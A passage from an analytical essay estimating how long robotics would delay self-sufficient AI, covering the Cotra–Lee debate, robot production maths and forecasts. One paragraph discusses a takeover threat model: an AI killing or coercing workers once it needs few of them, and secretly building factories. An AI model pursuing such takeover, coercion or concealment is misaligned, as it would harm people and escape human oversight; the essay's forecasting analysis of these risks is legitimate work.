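He expects people to remain useful for a long time even if robots improve steadily. A machine bolted to a factory floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, as long as someone carries the parts to it. So companies might automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire a person for the rest. The leftover tasks are scattered around the world, in mines, in crawl spaces and up telephone poles. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will take over most of them at once. She compares this with language models, which learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at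 around the same time.

Lee's most interesting argument is about tacit knowledge. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. The people trying to restart the factories would already have good hands, so better robot hands would not solve this problem.

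Cotra answers that AI companies have a strong incentive to train AI on these tasks, because chip production is already too slow for them. She also expects AI to become good enough at learning to start an unfamiliar job badly and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that replacing the staff would make a chip factory run much faster, although he agrees that building more factories would be profitable. His thought experiment probably makes the problem look harder than it is, since real companies would automate the work while the specialists were still there to teach the machines. The problem is more worrying for the thousands of obscure suppliers whose work nobody has much reason to automate.

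Cotra's forecast doesn't depend entirely on familiar robots, because a superintelligent system in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it could take decades. Nobody has built such machines, so this possibility makes the date more uncertain and doesn't help anyone estimate it.

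### How many people AI still needs

AI may be able to manage with far fewer people well before it can do without them. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. She suggests tracking this number as it falls, and asks when a much smaller group might be enough if AI instructed them through earpieces and watched through head-mounted cameras.

Lee thinks such an arrangement could work a decade or more before robots can do everything cost-effectively, if people were willing to put up with it, but that it would take far more than thousands of people, perhaps tens of millions. Cotra thinks thousands might be plausible if millions of robots did most of the work. In the biology trial, beginners who could consult AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than those who couldn't, so inexperienced workers with earpieces might also need a lot of practice.

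Cotra is interested in the number because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI that still needs tens of millions of workers can't kill them without losing labor it depends on, but one that needed only a few hundred might get by with people it had coerced or who had chosen to help. She also warns in Planned Obsolescence that AI might be able to control the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks, so being useful to it doesn't guarantee our safety. An AI planning a takeover would also find it hard to build factories in secret. Lee pointed out in a comment under an earlier article in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that a large factory generally needs a permit and a skilled workforce, and that some of the workers would probably notice what they were building.

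Cotra and Lee largely agree about what to watch. Cotra wants graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids companies make, and a survey of which jobs people still do in chip factories and power stations. Lee considers humanoids the best warning sign. He would change his mind if companies started making huge numbers of cheap, reliable ones, even with poor hands, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

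### From ten thousand robots to a hundred million

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. That estimate depends on how fast production grows. If factories start by making *R* robots a year and annual output doubles every *d* years, they will have made (*Rd*/ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*d*) − 1) robots after *t* years, where ln 2 is about 0.69. Starting at 10,000 a year, the total reaches 100 million after about 7 years if output doubles every six months, 13 years if it doubles every year and 24 years if it doubles every two years.

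The delay grows much more slowly than the number of robots required. Making a billion instead of 100 million takes about 3.3 more doublings, which adds less than two years at the fastest of these rates and about seven at the slowest.

Robots also wear out. If each one lasts five years, only those made in the last five years are still working. The table shows how many years pass before 100 million robots are working at the same time.

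| Annual output doubles every | No wear | Each lasts five years | Each lasts one year | Each lasts one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 7 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| One year | 13 | 13 | 14 | 19 |
| Two years | 24 | 24 | 27 | 38 |

Ordinary wear makes little difference while production is growing quickly, because most of the robots are new. The last column resembles Lee's example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week. The column exaggerates the problem, since repairing a robot is usually easier than building another. Wear matters more once growth stops. Keeping 100 million robots working takes 20 million replacements a year if each robot lasts five years, and 5.2 billion if each lasts a week.

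Lee's 10 to 20 years corresponds to doubling output roughly every 9 to 20 months, which is fast for a physical product. Subtracting those years from his 50 leaves about 30 to 40 for developing a good enough prototype, although subtracting a range from a median isn't strictly valid. So he and Cotra disagree mainly about how long it will take to make robots good enough, and much less about how long it will take to mass-produce them.

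Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. If that continued, factories would make about 75 million in 2031. But Denain and Rivière call the trend "probably anomalous", because it is easy to double a very small number and because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Output of four-legged robots, which customers already use for inspection and security, was 81,000 and doubling every ten months. In the much older robotic arm industry, factories made about 570,000 arms, and output was doubling every eight years.

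Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if demand for robots suddenly became huge at the end of 2027. Factories have increased output very quickly in wartime. American fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8 a year after it. But companies would first have to build the robot factories, which takes at least 6 to 9 months in China and usually more than two years in the West, though converting a car plant is quicker.

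They would also run short of reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, so the world's current supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any. Very dexterous hands would make the shortage worse, because Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand. Makers could expand production, since making reducers requires far less precision and cleanliness than making chips.

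Denain and Rivière conclude that companies could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and might reach 5 to 10 million. If output then doubled every year, companies would build another 100 million robots in about three years from a starting rate of 10 million a year, or in about five years from a rate of 2 million. They would therefore reach that total between the end of 2033 and early 2036. However, the calculation assumes that humanoids will be able to do most manual work by the end of 2027, and robots are not close to that now. If they need another ten years to get there, the timetable moves back ten years.

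### When robots build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they leave aside the possibility of robots building robots. Tom Davidson and a colleague consider this in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. In an industrial explosion, the physical counterpart of an intelligence explosion, robot factories build more and better robot factories, which build still more.

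They expect it to happen in three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because individual workers would become about twice as productive, firms would run about three times as well, and office workers with nothing left to do would double the manual workforce.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots without human help.
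3. Much smaller machines take over, because small things can copy themselves faster. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests that machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

The tenfold gain seems optimistic. The best firms may be three times as productive as the average firm partly because they have better equipment or products, which an AI can't supply just by giving good instructions.

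Forethought estimates the speed of the second stage in two ways. Each year, American manufacturers produce goods worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment. If all those goods were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and Forethought thinks better management by AI could reduce this to a year or less. The second estimate is based on how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A $100,000 humanoid working day and night might do work worth $240,000 a year, which would cover its cost in five months. Allowing for the cost and delay of building new factories raises the estimate to about a year.

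Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gets a similar result by a more careful method in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and it reinvested everything it made. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years including construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

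Binder estimates that a robot would pay for itself in only six weeks. He and Forethought value a year of a robot's work at almost the same amount, but he assumes that factories can make the robot for $30,000. Neither calculation includes the cost of building new factories, so the estimates for the whole economy are more reliable.

Even a constant doubling time would produce very fast growth, and the doubling time could shorten because experience usually makes production cheaper. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Going from 100,000 robots to 100 million takes about ten doublings. If the first takes a year and the growth rate doubles over every three doublings, all ten take about 4.4 years instead of ten. In their podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why the case for self-reinforcing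 growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. One difference is that improving software becomes harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, whereas a factory can build a second factory without any new ideas.

Factories need raw materials and energy. Binder thinks that cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and that replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years. In response to Lee's point about the last few tasks, he argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people would no longer be busy with the other 19.

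That is a good answer to how fast the economy can grow. But an economy in which people do one task in 20 would still stop if they all died, even if its machines produced twenty times as much as we do today, so it would not be self-sufficient by Cotra's definition.

All of these calculations start from the point at which AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. They give little idea of how long it will take to get there.

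### Whether better AI would produce better robots

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* disputes that a superintelligent AI would solve the remaining problems of robotics very quickly, since robotics takes more than intelligence. An AI can test an improved version of itself inside a computer, but someone has to test a new robot in the real world, where attempts are slow and failures are expensive.

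Better software also wouldn't improve the hardware. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand. Inference Magazine cites an advanced five-fingered robot hand that can lift only 4 kilograms, and a hand from the robot maker Unitree that has 94 touch sensors, a tiny fraction of the number in a human hand. A British government research programme is funding work on artificial skins and muscles that might close these gaps. An AI could suggest materials or work out where to put the sensors, but simulation is an imperfect substitute for testing a new skin through a month of hard use.

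A reader replied in the comments that an AI wouldn't need to invent better robots before doing useful work. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot remotely in hours, so a superintelligent AI should do at least as well. Binder makes much the same argument, pointing out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s and that amputees have farmed and welded with simple hooks.

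Researchers could use remote control to test whether robots' brains or bodies are the bigger problem. If a skilled operator can do a job through an existing robot, a good enough AI should be able to do it too. If nobody can, even after plenty of practice, the problem is probably the robot or the operator's connection to it. Researchers could count how many of the jobs in a chip factory or a power station operators can do this way. As far as physical skill goes, Cotra's forecast is more plausible if operators can already do most of them, and Lee's is more plausible if there are many they can't do.

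AI would still speed up research on the remaining jobs. Suppose that self-sufficient AI is 20 years away without this help, with ten years for research and ten for building factories. If a superintelligent AI arrived today and made the research ten times as fast, the research would take one year and the whole project 11. If three of the ten research years consisted of physical tests that nobody could hurry, the project would take 13.7 years. If there were no such tests and the AI could also build the factories twice as fast, it would take six.

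The delay also depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it arrived today, the project would finish in 11 years. If the same AI arrived in five years, halfway through the research, the project would finish 15.5 years from now, or 10.5 years after the AI arrived. An earlier superintelligence therefore brings self-sufficient AI forward, but it may lengthen the delay between the two.

The same reasoning gives some reason to doubt Lee's median of 50 years. He has said that AI might well have the necessary mental abilities within ten years. Suppose his 50 years consist of 35 for research and 15 for production, and AI makes the research ten times as fast from year ten. The project would then take 27.5 years. Lee may already have allowed for some help from AI, but then he must expect the problems to be extremely hard. Otherwise, he must think AI would speed up the research very little. Inference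 Magazine's argument gives that view some support, but it seems unlikely that something much cleverer than any engineer would speed up almost none of the remaining 25 years of robotics research.

### What forecasters expect

On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,800 people have predicted when the first "weakly general" AI will appear, and about 1,900 have predicted when the first "general" AI will. To count as general, an AI has to control a robot and, according to the blog Forecasting AI Futures, be able to put together a model of a Ferrari racing car.

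In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI. By 26 October the medians had moved to September 2027 and November 2030, narrowing the gap between them from about four years to a little over three.

The general system has to meet other demanding conditions besides the robot task, so this gap doesn't measure the delay that robots cause. Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced*, includes a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify the machine, and participants can send pictures and sound as well as text. The robot task, assembling a model car, is also quite modest, and a machine that can do it may be useless in a mine.

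Metaculus forecasters have also estimated how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligence will appear, and their median is 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the system that can build the model car. Only 357 people answered this question, and medians from different groups can't really be added. Still, the result suggests that many forecasters don't think superintelligence requires skill with robots.

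Metaculus forecasters have also become more optimistic about robots. In October 2025, they gave a 45 per cent chance that before 2030 someone would sell a general-purpose robot for under $20,000 that could learn new tasks from video. By July 2026 their estimate had risen to 74 per cent, though a robot could meet that description and still be slow and unreliable.

Forecasts of when AI will automate computer-based work vary widely, even though they hardly involve robots. Early this year, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He means AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert expected artificial general intelligence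 in 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100.

The lack of robots can't explain why the experts' date is so late, because the institute's definition covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical. The definition is still demanding, because the AI has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every one of those occupations, including any that depend on judgement over long projects. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

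### The delay for each milestone

The lack of robots need not delay superhuman computer-based work. AI may have to wait for chips, but people can make those.

The estimates for the other milestones depend on when that one arrives, so suppose it arrives in 2030. Cotra's forecast would then put self-sufficient AI at most about six years later. Her more detailed timetable in Planned Obsolescence implies a similar delay. She expects that in about five years AI research will go faster without people. AI would then quickly learn physical skills, and the main job would be to manufacture enough robots. Lee's median implies a delay of about 46 years for self-sufficient AI, and his estimate of production time implies roughly 26 to 36 years for a robot that matches the human body. Even the longest of these delays is less than half the extra century that Chalmers allowed for embodiment.

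For robots that can do nearly all physical work better than people, a delay of five to 15 years seems more likely than a much shorter or longer one. Robots have learned individual skills faster than some experts expected, and an AI that was already superhuman at programming and engineering design should speed up the rest. But reliability has improved slowly, and Brooks expects even minimally dexterous humanoids to take more than ten years to become profitable. The delay could be much shorter than five years only if existing robot bodies were already nearly good enough.

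Self-sufficient AI would probably take longer, because machines would have to do every necessary job in enough places, including rare repairs that nobody had thought to automate. Building 100 million robots could take about four years if robots built one another and production kept accelerating, or 13 years if annual output started at 10,000 and doubled every year. Some of this building could happen while engineers were still improving the robots. A delay of 10 to 30 years therefore seems reasonable, though this is a rough judgement. The delay could be much shorter if people had already built millions of robots for commercial reasons by 2030. It could be much longer if a few obscure jobs still needed people, or if governments decided to keep people in charge of those jobs.
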